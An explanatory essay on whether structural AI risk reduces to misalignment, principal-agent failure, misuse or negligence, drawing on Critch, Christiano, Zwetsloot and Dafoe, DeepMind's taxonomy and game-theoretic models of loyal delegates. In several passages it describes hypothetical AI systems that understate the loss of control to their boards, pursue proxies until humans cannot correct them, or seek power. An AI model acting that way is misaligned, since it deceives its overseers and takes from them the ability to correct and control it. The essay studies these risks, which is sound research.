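# Whether structural AI risk reduces to misalignment or principal-agent failure

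## What the dispute is about

Structural AI risk is the risk of harm from the incentives and relations among the people, firms and states that use AI, rather than from the fault of any one system or person. Researchers disagree about whether it is a separate kind of risk. Some hold that competition and institutions could lead to an AI catastrophe even if every AI system did what its owner wanted and every owner was careful. Others reply that these scenarios, when described in enough detail, turn out to involve an AI system that didn't do what its owner wanted, or a person who was malicious or careless.

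Suppose that four freight companies each let an AI system negotiate and sign their contracts. Each system tries to do what its company's board wants and answers the board's questions honestly. The boards are also careful, and at first two directors at each company read every large contract before the AI system signs it, which takes three days. Then one company loses a few orders to delay, and its board cuts the review to an afternoon. Customers move to the faster company. The other three boards ask their AI systems what to do, are correctly told that a company that keeps the three-day review will lose most of its business, and shorten their reviews too. After a few more rounds of cuts, no director reads the contracts at all. The AI systems now deal mostly with other automated firms, under contracts that no director could explain, and the companies have become hard to steer or stop. All four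 boards would have preferred that everyone keep the three-day review, but no board could bring that about alone.

This case is invented, and at its end four companies are out of their directors' control. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2021) told similar but much longer stories, in which automated companies keep trading until humanity dies out and "no single source of human or automated agency is the cause". The dispute is about whether such stories are coherent. A sceptic will ask why four honest and capable AI systems never proposed an agreement to keep the three days, or whether directors who stop reading contracts still count as careful.

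### Misalignment, disloyalty, misuse and negligence

Much depends on what "obedient" means. In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2018) defined an AI system as aligned with an operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants it to do. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), he called this property intent alignment and a system that lacks it misaligned. His stock example was a system that wants the long-run future to contain a lot of paperclips, while humanity wants to flourish. The operator is the principal, and the AI system is the agent that acts on the principal's behalf. Intent alignment of one AI system with one principal is called single-single alignment. If we treat a board as one principal, each of the freight companies has single-single alignment.

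Christiano's definition concerns motives, not knowledge or skill. An assistant who buys you apples, believing you like them, is aligned with you even if you prefer oranges. An aligned AI system can likewise misunderstand an instruction, overlook a side effect, or even build a misaligned successor while trying to build an aligned one. Christiano acknowledged that the definition is extremely imprecise, and he found "what the operator wants" harder to define than "trying".

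People also use the word "misaligned" more loosely, for any AI behaviour that turns out badly. Gerrit Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, warns against confusing the two senses. He imagines an AI system that invents the Transformer (the neural-network design behind today's language models) in the year 2000. The system did nothing wrong by the intentions and knowledge of the time. If Transformers later contributed to some great harm, anyone judging by results would have to call the system misaligned after the fact. The present dispute is open only under the narrower sense, because the looser one would count every catastrophe that involves AI as misalignment by definition.

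Economists knew a version of the same problem long before AI. A company's shareholder wants a good return, but the manager who runs the company may want a larger staff, a quiet life, or a bonus that depends on this year's figures. The shareholder cannot watch every decision or write a contract that covers every situation, and she often cannot enforce the contract she has. Economists call this the principal-agent problem, with the shareholder as principal and the manager as agent. A principal-agent failure occurs when the agent acts against the principal's interests because the principal cannot adequately monitor the agent or write or enforce an adequate contract. This definition covers a misaligned AI system that exploits its owner's blind spots, but it also covers a self-serving manager or an official who serves a donor at the voters' expense, whether or not AI is involved. It excludes honest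 errors, such as a loyal manager misjudging the market.

Misuse is a person's deliberate use of AI to harm others or to seize power. Grey and Segerie (2025) point out in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that the AI system may still work exactly as its designers intended. Negligence is a failure to take the care that a person or organisation could reasonably have taken. Großmann notes that the law judges negligence by what someone could have known beforehand, so a bad outcome alone does not prove it.

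People disagree about where negligence ends and structural risk begins. In *Why I hate the “accident vs. misuse” AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), the machine-learning researcher David Krueger wrote that the large majority of existential risk from AI is structural, "like climate change". He expects reckless deployment by people who do not want to destroy the world but will accept some risk of doing so for a large personal benefit. He thinks calling the result an accident lets them off too lightly, while calling it misuse suggests a villain. One reader objected that "structural" lets people off even more lightly, because it sounds as if no specific person or organisation was in the wrong.

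### Accidents, misuse and structure

The vocabulary of structural risk comes largely from *Thinking About Risks From AI*, a short article that the AI governance scholars Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe published in February 2019. At the time, most writers on the subject sorted AI risks into misuse and accidents. An accident is a case where a system behaves in ways nobody intended, such as when a self-driving car misreads its surroundings. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that people who think in these two categories tend to look only at the last step of a causal chain, which is either the person who misused the technology or the system that failed. They then think of remedies for that step, such as ethical guidelines for engineers, restrictions on obviously dangerous technology, and punishment of culprits. The chain is often much longer, and governments could intervene earlier in it.

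Their example is the European railway system before the First World War. Mobilisation by rail depended on interlocking schedules, so a government had to decide fast and could not mobilise only partially. On one prominent interpretation, these constraints contributed to the outbreak and scope of a war that resulted largely from defensive decisions and uncertainty. Zwetsloot and Dafoe concede that historians still debate how much the railways mattered. They use the example to argue that a technology can do far-reaching damage even when it works as intended and nobody misuses it.

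Zwetsloot and Dafoe distinguish structural risk from misuse and accidents by what would have to change to prevent the harm. Someone worried about misuse would change a malicious individual's motives or access, and someone worried about accidents would want a more patient, competent or cautious engineer. In both cases, one agent could have made the harm much less likely by behaving differently. Zwetsloot and Dafoe assume that in many situations no such agent exists, and that the level of risk would stay about the same if any one party behaved differently. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

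Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue that AI can change the structure within which people decide. Their main example is nuclear deterrence. A state feels safe from a first strike as long as it can strike back with the missiles and submarines that survive. AI and other new technologies might let a rival process enough surveillance data to track and destroy those forces. A government that feared this would have a reason to escalate first in a crisis, even if its aims were purely defensive. A resulting war need not involve any AI systems, but AI would have made it more likely. Zwetsloot and Dafoe add that it remains to be seen how plausible this scenario is. They see a similar pressure in cyber operations if AI strengthens attack more than defence. They also extend the point to economic life, where AI may favour very large firms, make it more attractive to replace workers with capital, and make personal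 data cheaper to collect and sell.

Structure can also change how people build and use AI. In early 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash, although commentators had first blamed its vision system. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and because they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering closing the self-driving unit. More engineers, or better ones, might have helped, but the pressure would have remained. Zwetsloot and Dafoe find the same pattern between states, where no common authority can set the rules. Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, knew that autonomous weapons could cause accidents. He thought that the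 United States would adopt them only if its adversaries did so first and gained an advantage by "operating at machine speed".

The two directions have different implications for whether structural risk reduces to misalignment or principal-agent failure. In the railway and nuclear examples, nothing malfunctions and it is hard to point to a culprit. In the Uber crash, by contrast, engineers had turned off a brake, and a person could accept everything Zwetsloot and Dafoe write about their incentives and still call it negligence. Krueger cautions that a risk can be structural and also involve out-of-control AI, so the labels need not exclude each other.

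Later authors use the category but disagree about what it covers. In 2025 Google DeepMind listed structural risks alongside misuse, misalignment and mistakes. Axios, in *It's time to start preparing for AGI, Google says* (2025), summarised them as harm from the interaction of AI agents "with no one system at fault", which would leave out a nuclear war fought without AI. Grey and Segerie write about systemic risks, such as the concentration of power or people's growing dependence on machines, and hold that these can arise without any single AI system behaving badly. They treat races and coordination failures separately, as amplifiers that make misuse, misalignment and systemic risk more likely. A reader who sees competition only as an amplifier is partway to thinking that the harm itself must have another source.

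### Three claims of reduction

People who say that structural risk reduces to something more familiar may mean any of three things, whatever test of reduction they use.

Reduction to misalignment is the claim that every plausible catastrophe of this sort depends on at least one AI system that pursues something other than what its principal wants. On this view, an AI system that really tried to serve its freight company would have seen the trouble coming, told the board, and looked for a deal with the other three. Defenders of the claim usually add a condition about the alignment tax, which is the speed, money or capability an actor gives up to keep its AI aligned and overseen. If aligned systems are much slower or more expensive than misaligned ones, competition may drive firms to use the misaligned ones, and a defender can then say that competition caused the harm through misalignment.

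Someone who argues that structural risk reduces to principal-agent failure can grant that all the AI systems are loyal and look for disloyalty among people and firms. Perhaps the directors of the freight companies were protecting their own positions, while the shareholders, if asked, would have accepted lower profits to keep the companies under human control. Politicians may likewise have failed the citizens they represent. This claim is broader than the claim that structural risk reduces to misalignment, because the unfaithful agent may be a person or a firm as well as an AI system.

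Reduction to misuse or negligence is a claim about people's conduct, namely that in every such catastrophe somebody meant harm, grabbed power, or took less care than they reasonably could have. The directors who stopped reading contracts may have taken too little care, but if the alternative was bankruptcy, it is less clear what more one could reasonably have asked of them.

A person can accept one of these claims and reject another. For example, someone might think that catastrophe would still be quite possible with perfectly aligned AI, and also that some human would always be to blame for it.

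### Who holds what, and why it matters

Critch and Krueger hold that aligning individual systems would not remove the danger. Jan Kulveit, David Duvenaud and colleagues agree in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), where they expect people to lose influence over the economy, culture and the state bit by bit as AI replaces them, without any coordinated seizure of power. Christiano and Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on alignment, replied to Critch in 2021 that the AI systems in his stories looked misaligned in the ordinary sense. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, cited both of them in a 2025 comment on *Gradual Disempowerment*. He doubts that gradual disempowerment is plausible once single-single alignment comes with a minimal alignment tax, though he worries that some humans will use AI to grab power from others. Tom Davidson, a researcher on the effects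 of advanced AI, grants in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that there are coherent scenarios in which all humans lose power despite aligned AI. He guesses that these are ten times less likely than extreme power concentration, where a few people hold most power, or a catastrophe from misalignment. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, belong to neither camp, since they expect misaligned AI to kill everyone before a world of obedient systems could go wrong. Großmann quotes a 2026 statement from their institute that AI development should stop "until such a time as the alignment problem has been solved".

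The practical question is whether technical alignment work would be enough. If structural risk reduces to misalignment, then engineers who learn to build cheap, reliably aligned AI will also have dealt with the freight companies and larger cases like them. Davidson comes close to this view when he calls gradual disempowerment a useful lens on misalignment and power concentration rather than an important separate risk. If only the claim about principal-agent failure holds, company law, auditors and voters would still be needed after alignment is solved. Misuse and negligence call for liability, punishment and limits on access.

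If none of the three claims holds, the danger would remain even if every party were loyal, well-meaning and careful. Critch therefore thinks that aligning or shutting down particular AI systems or companies will not be enough. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue for norms and institutions that shift many parties' behaviour at once, and cite the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Montreal Protocol as evidence that states sometimes manage this. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) applies the worry to states, arguing that a state that puts other aims ahead of power will probably fall behind rivals that seek power above all, and that this pressure could cause a catastrophe "even if the system is aligned".

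The remedies conflict less than the theories do. Critch regards work on individual agents and work on competitive pressure as complementary, and arguably both necessary. Davidson grants that competition can make misalignment much harder to handle, so someone who accepts the reduction to misalignment may still want a treaty against racing as a way of getting aligned AI.

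## What it would mean for structural risk to reduce to something else

The claim that structural risk reduces to misalignment, or to another familiar failure, can mean at least four things. It can be a claim about definition ("structural risk" is a new name for an old problem) or about causes (the catastrophe would not happen without the familiar failure). It can also be a claim about explanation or about which remedies work. The claim may be true in one of these senses and false in another.

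### Four tests

The definition test is easy to pass because "alignment" can be defined broadly. Critch and Krueger wrote in 2020 about "multi-multi alignment", roughly the problem of getting many AI systems to serve many principals at once. Someone who uses "alignment" this broadly can call the freight companies' loss of control an alignment failure, since the four AI systems together did not serve the four boards together. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind Google DeepMind's list of risks, uses the word more narrowly. It calls an AI system misaligned if the system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent, and it classes most failures of multi-multi alignment as primarily structural risks. Both vocabularies describe the same events, so we don't learn how to prevent those events by choosing between them.

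In law, a but-for cause of a harm is something without which the harm would not have happened. Misalignment is a but-for cause of a catastrophe if the catastrophe would not have happened had every AI system involved been aligned and everything else stayed the same. Greenblatt's doubt about gradual disempowerment has this form. But aligning the systems may change other things too. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that aligned general-purpose AI would create a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse, and that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase it. If they are right, malicious people could use obedient AI to cause a catastrophe even in a world without misalignment. That would show that misalignment was not necessary for the catastrophe, but it would not be evidence of a separate structural risk.

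The explanation test is whether a list of what went wrong inside particular agents explains why the catastrophe happened. Every social catastrophe consists of things that people, firms and machines did, so a reduction must also claim that some of them failed in one of the familiar ways. Shah and colleagues treat misalignment as a property of the AI system itself, which an examiner can in principle assess for given inputs by looking at the model alone. For misuse, mistakes and structural risks, the examiner also has to look at how people use the system. An engineer who examined the four freight systems and found no fault in any of them would have to look elsewhere for the explanation.

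Even when some agent is at fault, the fault may explain little about the outcome. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch gives the example of a group walking to a restaurant. If someone distracts one of the walkers, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up, and it hardly matters who is in front. A process like this, which continues whichever agents carry out its steps, is a robust agent-agnostic process, or RAAP. Similarly, if any of the four freight companies could have cut its review first with the same result, we learn little from finding out which one did.

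The intervention test is about which remedy would work. Critch points out that it can be easier to talk the whole group out of going to the restaurant than to talk one member out of it. A regulator might likewise find it easier to impose a three-day review on all four freight companies than to persuade one board to keep the review and lose its customers. The result can differ from that of the but-for test, where it doesn't matter whether anyone could bring about the imagined change. Perfectly aligned AI might prevent a catastrophe but be much harder to achieve than a treaty, or the reverse might be true.

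### Google DeepMind's definition

Shah and colleagues count a harm as structural if it arises from the interaction of several people, organisations or AI systems, and if changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have been enough to prevent it. The freight case fits this definition. If one company's board had behaved differently, or its AI system had been even better aligned, the other three companies would have carried on and taken its business.

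Because of the word "one", a harm can meet Google DeepMind's definition without counting against the reduction to misalignment. Suppose that all four freight systems had been slightly misaligned and had understated the loss of control to their boards. Fixing one of them would have changed nothing, so the harm is structural by this definition. But fixing all four might have prevented it, in which case the harm would reduce to misalignment. Now suppose instead that a catastrophe needs both a commercial race and one badly misaligned system. This harm is not structural by the definition, because aligning that one system would have prevented it, even though ending the race would have prevented it too. To test the reduction, one has to ask whether a harm would still occur if every AI system were aligned at once.

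Later in the same paper, Shah and colleagues also describe structural risks as harms that no human or AI system intends and that develop slowly enough to leave plenty of time, in principle, for someone to counteract them. A harm can fit either this description or the earlier one without fitting both. Their examples include a gradual loss of human control as AI systems take over political and economic responsibilities, for which they cite both Critch and *Gradual Disempowerment*.

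This is less of a problem for them than it may seem, because they say their four areas are neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive. They grouped together harms that call for similar remedies, which is closer to the intervention test. They leave structural risks out of their plan, saying that these often need new norms or institutions and are much harder for an AI developer to address. They still expect technical work to help. For instance, if engineers learn to align models to arbitrary targets, governments could hold models to rules that nobody can write down precisely.

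### Two causes and a harm of 100

Suppose a catastrophe does 100 units of harm, and the two possible causes are misaligned AI and unchecked competition. The table gives the harm for each combination of causes under three assumptions about how the world works.

| Causes present | Both are needed | Either is enough | Only misalignment does harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Misalignment only | 0 | 100 | 100 |
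| Competition only | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Both | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The but-for test starts from the bottom row and removes one cause. If both causes are needed, removing misalignment lowers the harm from 100 to 0, so the test attributes 100 to misalignment. It attributes another 100 to competition for the same reason, which makes 200 in total for a harm of 100. If either cause is enough on its own, removing one leaves the harm at 100, so the test attributes nothing to either, although the example contains no other cause.

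The Shapley value avoids both results. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide the gains from cooperation among the cooperators. Applied to harm, each cause's share is the harm it adds when the causes arrive one at a time, averaged over every possible order. If two causes are both needed, the first to arrive adds 0 and the second adds 100, so each averages 50. If either is enough, the first adds 100 and the second adds 0, so each again averages 50. The shares always add up to the whole harm. Critch himself suggested the Shapley value in his exchange with Christiano, as a way to define "mostly because of".

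When both causes are needed, either aligned AI or the absence of competition would have prevented the catastrophe. The but-for test can therefore show that misalignment was necessary, but that isn't enough for a reduction. A reduction requires something like the right-hand column, where misalignment does the harm with or without competition, and competition alone does none. There the but-for test and the Shapley value both assign 100 to misalignment and 0 to competition. Even then, if competition drove firms to use misaligned systems, ending competition would have prevented the harm.

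The Shapley value is a poor guide to how to reduce the danger. It assigns half the harm to each cause, whether both are needed or either alone is enough. But fixing one cause prevents all of the harm if both are needed, and none of it if either alone is enough.

### The flash war

Both causes are needed in the flash war, one of Critch's shorter stories. Two countries each develop AI to monitor the other's weapons, and each hopes to deter an attack. In one version, each country sets its system to respond to a perceived attack by automatically annihilating the enemy and its allies. Country A's system malfunctions, and the resulting war kills everyone. In the other version, people watch the system's outputs and have public instructions to retaliate, and the malfunctioning system misinforms them.

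The war would not have happened that day without the malfunction, and the false alarm would probably not have led to war without the policy of mutual annihilation. The but-for test assigns 100 to each of these causes, while the Shapley value assigns 50 to each. Critch similarly grants that one could call the war an accident and that more reliable detection would make it less likely, but he regards the practice of deterring threats with threats as an essential cause as well. In his view, a single event can be both a harmful accident and a harmful RAAP. Both versions involve deterring threats with threats, although a machine orders the retaliation in one and people order it in the other.

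These shares depend on how we count the causes. If we count each country's policy separately, and assume that the catastrophe needs both policies and the malfunction, there are three necessary causes and each gets a third. The standoff's share rises from 50 to about 67 percent, although nothing in the story has changed.

It also matters whether we ask about this particular war or about any war of this kind. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the standoff lasts fifty years and that there is a 2% chance each year that a false alarm starts a war. The chance of war over the period is then 1 − 0.98<sup>50</sup>, or about 64%. Preventing one day's false alarm would barely change this figure. Better detectors that halved the yearly chance would lower it to about 39%, and abandoning the policy would remove this route to war.

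The flash war would also be a catastrophe without misalignment in Christiano's sense. A faulty warning system is not pursuing a goal that its government dislikes, and Shah and colleagues would probably call its false alarm a mistake, because the system did not know that its output would cause harm. If the story is plausible, it gives a reason to doubt that every such catastrophe needs a misaligned AI system. It is much weaker evidence against the reduction to negligence, because a government that makes annihilation depend on a fallible detector has arguably been careless. Somewhat awkwardly, Google DeepMind's but-for definition implies that the war, taken by itself, was not structural, because repairing Country A's system would have prevented it.

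### How strong "aligned" has to be

The but-for test involves imagining that AI is aligned, so its result depends on what "aligned" means. In a 2025 reply to Davidson, Kulveit said the debate would benefit from specifying the term better. He proposed a fairly weak sense, in which an AI system does what its developer wants and approves, and resolves conflicts between those wants in a way that is "not egregiously bad". Kulveit thinks the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment require neither misalignment in this sense nor a concentration of power among a few humans. He accepts that they do rely on misalignment if "aligned" means something much stronger, such as carrying out humanity's coherent extrapolated volition, which is roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought about it for longer.

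If misalignment means any failure to carry out humanity's extrapolated volition (the strong sense), structural risk reduces to it almost by definition. People who had thought it over would presumably not want to lose control of their future by accident, so AI systems that let this happen would be misaligned unless they had tried to prevent it and lacked the knowledge or power. But this reduction is not very useful, because misalignment in the strong sense would remain even if engineers learned to build AI that faithfully does whatever its owner asks. To be aligned in this sense, a freight company's system would have to put humanity's interests ahead of the board's, and the board might well choose a different system.

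Under the weak sense of alignment, people still disagree about what would happen. Davidson answered that if AI were aligned in Kulveit's weak sense, he would be much less worried about gradual disempowerment than about power-seeking AI. He was less sure about a case where the AI resolved conflicts badly and hid this. Another reader found the comparison odd, because AI that did what its developers wanted would presumably not seek power either. Davidson's remark makes more sense if he was comparing a world where developers achieve this level of alignment, and gradual disempowerment is the remaining worry, with a world where they don't.

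AI could also fall between being weakly aligned and trying to take over. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson considers a version of gradual disempowerment that relies on an intermediate level of misalignment, with no AI system seeking power. He considers this version distinct and worth some consideration, though only possibly plausible. Under the but-for test it would count as a misalignment risk, but a safety team that tested its models only for power-seeking could miss it.

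### Alignment as a matter of degree

Critch objected in 2021 that Christiano treated alignment as something a system either has or lacks. Critch prefers to treat it as a quantity, or as a process that increases the quantity, and he thinks it unsafe to round a number close to 1 up to exactly 1. He illustrated this by noting that 1 to the power of a million is 1, whereas 0.9999 to the power of a million is almost zero (about 4 × 10<sup>−44</sup>).

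He did not say what these numbers mean, but a natural reading is that 0.9999 is the chance that any one decision by an AI system serves its principal. If a million such decisions succeed or fail independently, some will almost certainly fail, and on average a hundred will. Independence is doubtful, however, because copies of the same model are likely to share the same flaws. At the opposite extreme, all million decisions succeed or fail together, with a 0.9999 chance that none fail and a one in ten thousand chance that all do. The average is still a hundred failures, but a small risk of total failure calls for different precautions from a steady trickle of errors.

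Some failures are also far less serious than a catastrophe. A hundred bad contracts in a million might be a better record than human negotiators have, and directors who still read the contracts could correct many of them. Critch's arithmetic supports his conclusion only if the errors accumulate, or if at least one is both very bad and irreversible. He considered whether systems that are already well aligned would tend to become perfectly aligned, so that small errors would shrink over time, but he doubted that this could happen to a system that started very far from perfection.

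Christiano was happy to talk about degrees of misalignment, and thought that even a single scale was too simple, but he still regarded the systems in Critch's stories as central examples of misalignment. If anything short of perfect alignment counts as misalignment, every catastrophe that involves AI will involve misaligned AI, and the reduction is again nearly true by definition. One of Kulveit's co-authors made a related complaint to Davidson, calling reliance on misalignment "an extremely weak condition" because current systems are not aligned either. It would be more informative to ask how quickly the danger falls as alignment improves while competition stays equally fierce, and whether some danger remains however good the alignment gets.

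### A category or a perspective

 

Clarke and Whittlestone (2022), in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, advise against treating structural risk as a fixed category. They describe structure primarily as a perspective, from which one asks how incentives make even competent and well-meaning people more likely to do something harmful. This perspective applies to any risk, including accidents and misuse, so they think it makes no sense to ask what proportion of existential risk from AI is structural, though one can ask how important structural causes are for a given risk, or how much a change in incentives would reduce it. In one of their examples, a researcher publishes a model to gain reputation, and other people then use it to spread misinformation. Those people are misusing the model, but the incentive to publish is part of the cause.

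Clarke and Whittlestone also discuss stories in which competent people without bad intent hand more and more control to AI because they would otherwise fall behind economically or militarily. They describe these as alignment failures with structural causes. If they are right, structure can be important in such a story even if the story contains misaligned AI.

Clarke later came to doubt the value of sorting risks at all. In a reply that appears in *All of Sam Clarke's Comments + Replies*, he largely agreed with Krueger's objection to calling the Uber crash an "accident". He wrote that one could label risks by whether they come mostly from incompetence, malice or incentives, but that the causes are often mixed and it was unclear what "mostly" meant. The Shapley value would give "mostly" a meaning, but only after someone had decided which causes to count. In the flash war, that decision changed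 the standoff's share from 50 to 67.

Critch thinks that accounts focused on agents complement those that are not. After one of the catastrophes he describes, one person could say that many agents contributed to the destruction of humanity and that none was primarily responsible. Another could say that competitive pressure gradually excluded humans from control. Critch compares these accounts to chemistry and biology, which both describe the human body without contradicting each other. The agent-focused account suggests giving every agent strong preferences against the marginalisation of humans, while the competition-focused account suggests reducing the pressure to a tolerable level and finding more cooperative ways for companies to deal with one another.

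Those who favour a reduction may be right that structural accounts describe nothing beyond what individual agents do. Most biologists similarly believe that a living body is made entirely of chemicals, and that biology is useful because it picks out patterns that a list of reactions would obscure. But this would not make structural risk a matter of misalignment or negligence. A complete chemical description of a sick body need not include a defective molecule, and a complete description of the four freight companies might not include a disloyal AI system or a careless director.

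## How loyal agents can still produce a bad outcome

Principal-agent theory, which economists use to study disloyal agents, does not explain what went wrong at the freight companies very well. The theory is mostly about trouble between one principal and her own agent, and here the trouble was among the four boards.

### What principal-agent theory covers

Principal-agent theory begins with what the principal cannot see. Suppose a manager can either work hard or coast. Hard work raises the chance of a good year from 50% to 75%, and the effort costs him the equivalent of $10,000. The shareholder sees only whether the year was good, and she can't fine him for a bad one. To make hard work worth his while, she has to promise a bonus of at least $40,000 for a good year, because a 25-percentage-point better chance of $40,000 is worth $10,000 to him. On average she then pays him $30,000 for effort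 that cost him $10,000. Economists call the other $20,000 an agency rent, which she would not have to pay if she could watch him work.

Robin Hanson (2019), in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, used this literature to argue against a scenario of Christiano's, in which AI systems pursue easily measured substitutes for what people want, such as profits or a low number of complaints, and gain influence until people can no longer correct them. Hanson replied that agency rents and losses plausibly grow roughly in proportion to the value of the work. Economists have found many things that make agents harder to manage, including hidden information, noisy results, and agents' ability to coordinate, but they have not found that smarter agents are worse. Most of their models already assume a perfectly rational agent, and the rents in them are typically modest. Hanson compared humanity to a twelve-year-old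 monarch who needs advisers, and he doubted that cleverer advisers would leave the child worse off.

Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, concluded that this literature provides little evidence for or against such scenarios. After an extensive search, they found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. Most models also assume that contracts are enforceable and that the principal knows every action open to the agent. Carlier and Davidson asked the economist Daniel Garrett about a hypothetical AI system that controls the climate. He replied that it is easy to write a model in which the principal rewards a fall in carbon dioxide emissions without knowing that a certain chemical reaction would achieve this and indirectly kill everyone. He suggested that economists give such cases little attention because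 the conclusion follows so immediately.

Carlier and Davidson also asked Christiano whether his scenario required enormous agency rents, and he said it didn't. Ordinary rents would make AI systems richer as a group, and people might later lose out in a conflict with them. Carlier and Davidson compare this to an agent who spends her pay on a gun and shoots the principal. The principal is much worse off, but his loss is not an agency rent because it has nothing to do with the task he gave her.

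The AI systems Christiano describes are still misaligned, so this exchange leaves open whether loyal ones could do comparable damage. Answering that question requires a model with more than one principal. As Sourbut, Hammond and Wood point out in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (2024), economists typically model a single principal with a single agent, which excludes conflict between principals.

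### A dilemma for loyal delegates

Two of the freight companies can each restrain themselves by keeping the three-day review or race by dropping it. Each board hands this decision to an AI delegate that knows the payoffs and cares only about its own board's result. The table lists company A's payoff first.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

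If B restrains, A's delegate gets its board 4 by racing and 3 by restraining. If B races, A's delegate gets its board 1 by racing and 0 by restraining. A's delegate therefore races whatever it expects B to do, and B's delegate reasons the same way. Each board ends up with 1, although each could have had 3. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and economists' models of AI races apply similar reasoning to safety precautions.

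Neither delegate deceived its board, shirked, or kept anything for itself. The boards could have watched every step and would have made the same choice, so there is no hidden action and no agency rent. The outcome doesn't count as misalignment under the but-for test either, because the delegates are already as loyal as they can be.

Although 3 was possible, A's delegate could not have obtained it alone. Once B's delegate was going to race, A's delegate could choose only between 1 and 0, so it did not serve its board badly by getting 1.

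### Repetition, contracts and readable code

The delegates might do better if they met more than once. Suppose that the companies face the same choice every month, and that each delegate values a payoff next month at δ times the same payoff now. This number δ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. Both delegates follow the rule of restraining until the other company races, and racing forever after that. A company that always restrains gets 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + …, which adds up to 3/(1 − δ). A company that starts racing gets 4 in the first month and 1 in every later month, which adds up to 4 + δ/(1 − δ). Restraint is at least as good if

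3/(1 − δ) ≥ 4 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 4 − 3δ, so restraint holds if δ is at least 1/3.

Companies that expect to compete for years can easily meet that condition, since they value next month's income almost as much as this month's. But δ also has to reflect the chance that there will be another round. Suppose a company values next month's income at 0.9 of this month's, and there is a 70% chance each month that one side wins the market for good. Its effective discount factor is then 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, which is too low, so it will race. Restraint is therefore harder to sustain when one side might soon win outright than when both expect the rivalry to continue. Each company also has to be able to tell when the other has raced. Even very patient delegates can keep racing each other, because if each expects the other to race forever, neither gains by holding back.

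A binding contract works even if the companies meet only once. Suppose both promise to pay a penalty of 2 for racing. Racing against a company that restrains now yields 2 instead of 4, and racing against a company that races yields −1 instead of 1. Restraint is better in both cases, so both companies restrain and neither pays the penalty. Any penalty above 1 would work. Both boards would want to sign, since each company gets 3 if both restrain and only 1 if both race, but someone has to detect violations and collect the penalty. Enforcement is easier for two companies under one legal system than for two rival states.

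The third way out is available to software but hardly to people. Suppose each board submits a program that can read the other board's program before it acts. Both submit one that restrains if the two programs are identical and races otherwise, so both programs restrain. If A's board swaps in a program that always races, the programs will no longer match and B's will race too, leaving A with 1 instead of 3. Neither board gains by switching. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz called this a program equilibrium in 2004. This simple version is brittle, because an extra space in one of the programs would start a race. Each side also needs to know that the other will run the code it has shown, and reading the billions of numbers inside a language model reveals little about what the model will do.

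These solutions add future dealings between the parties, a court, or a way to inspect the other side, without making the delegates any more loyal. A defender of reduction can reply that capable AI systems would set up such an arrangement themselves, but that depends on their ability to bargain, which loyalty alone doesn't guarantee.

### Delegation games

Sourbut and colleagues formalize this distinction between loyalty and cooperation. In a delegation game, several principals each hand all their decisions to their own agent, and the agents then play a game with each other. In one example, two self-driving cars must choose between a motorway and a beach road. The motorway is worth 6 to each car and the beach road 2, but if both cars take the same road, congestion reduces each car's payoff by 3 on the motorway or 2 on the beach road. Each car does better on the motorway whatever the other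 does, so both take it and get 3. If they had split up, they would have got 6 and 2, for a total of 8 instead of 6. If the passengers want what the cars want, they are worse off in total because of congestion, even though both cars were obedient.

The table gives values for the two freight delegates on Sourbut and colleagues' four measures, each on a scale from 0 to 1. I calculated collective alignment using the settings from the paper's experiments.

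| Measure | What a score of 1 means | Freight delegates |
|---|---|---|
| Individual alignment | The agent has the same preferences as its principal | 1 |
| Individual capability | The agent responds as well as possible to what the others do | 1 |
| Collective alignment | All the agents have the same preferences | about 0.11 |
| Collective capability | The agents reach the best total result that their individual skill allows | 0 |

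Sourbut and colleagues measure individual alignment by rescaling the principal's and the agent's payoffs, so that the choice of units doesn't matter, and then calculating how far apart the two are. Opposite preferences score 0. Collective capability is how much of the distance from the worst equilibrium to the best achievable result the agents cover. The worst equilibrium is the worst outcome in which no agent could do better by changing only its own move. Any method of covering that distance counts, including contracts, communication and institutions.

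Their main theorem puts an upper limit on how much welfare the principals lose, compared with the best achievable average. The limit is the sum of terms for disloyalty, individual mistakes and failure to cooperate, plus a remainder that is zero if the agents weigh the principals' interests against each other correctly. For the freight delegates, only the cooperation term is nonzero. It equals (1 − collective capability) × (best average − worst equilibrium average), or (1 − 0) × (3 − 1) = 2. The boards' actual average loss is also 3 − 1 = 2, so the limit is exact here and the failure to cooperate accounts for the entire loss.

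The loss can be far larger than in the freight example. Sourbut and colleagues prove that even when every agent is perfectly loyal and individually capable, the only equilibrium can lose nearly all of the difference between the best and worst possible outcomes. For example, if the payoffs are changed so that each company gets 99 from mutual restraint, 100 from racing alone, 0 from being left behind, and 1 from mutual racing, the delegates still race, and each board gets 1 instead of 99.

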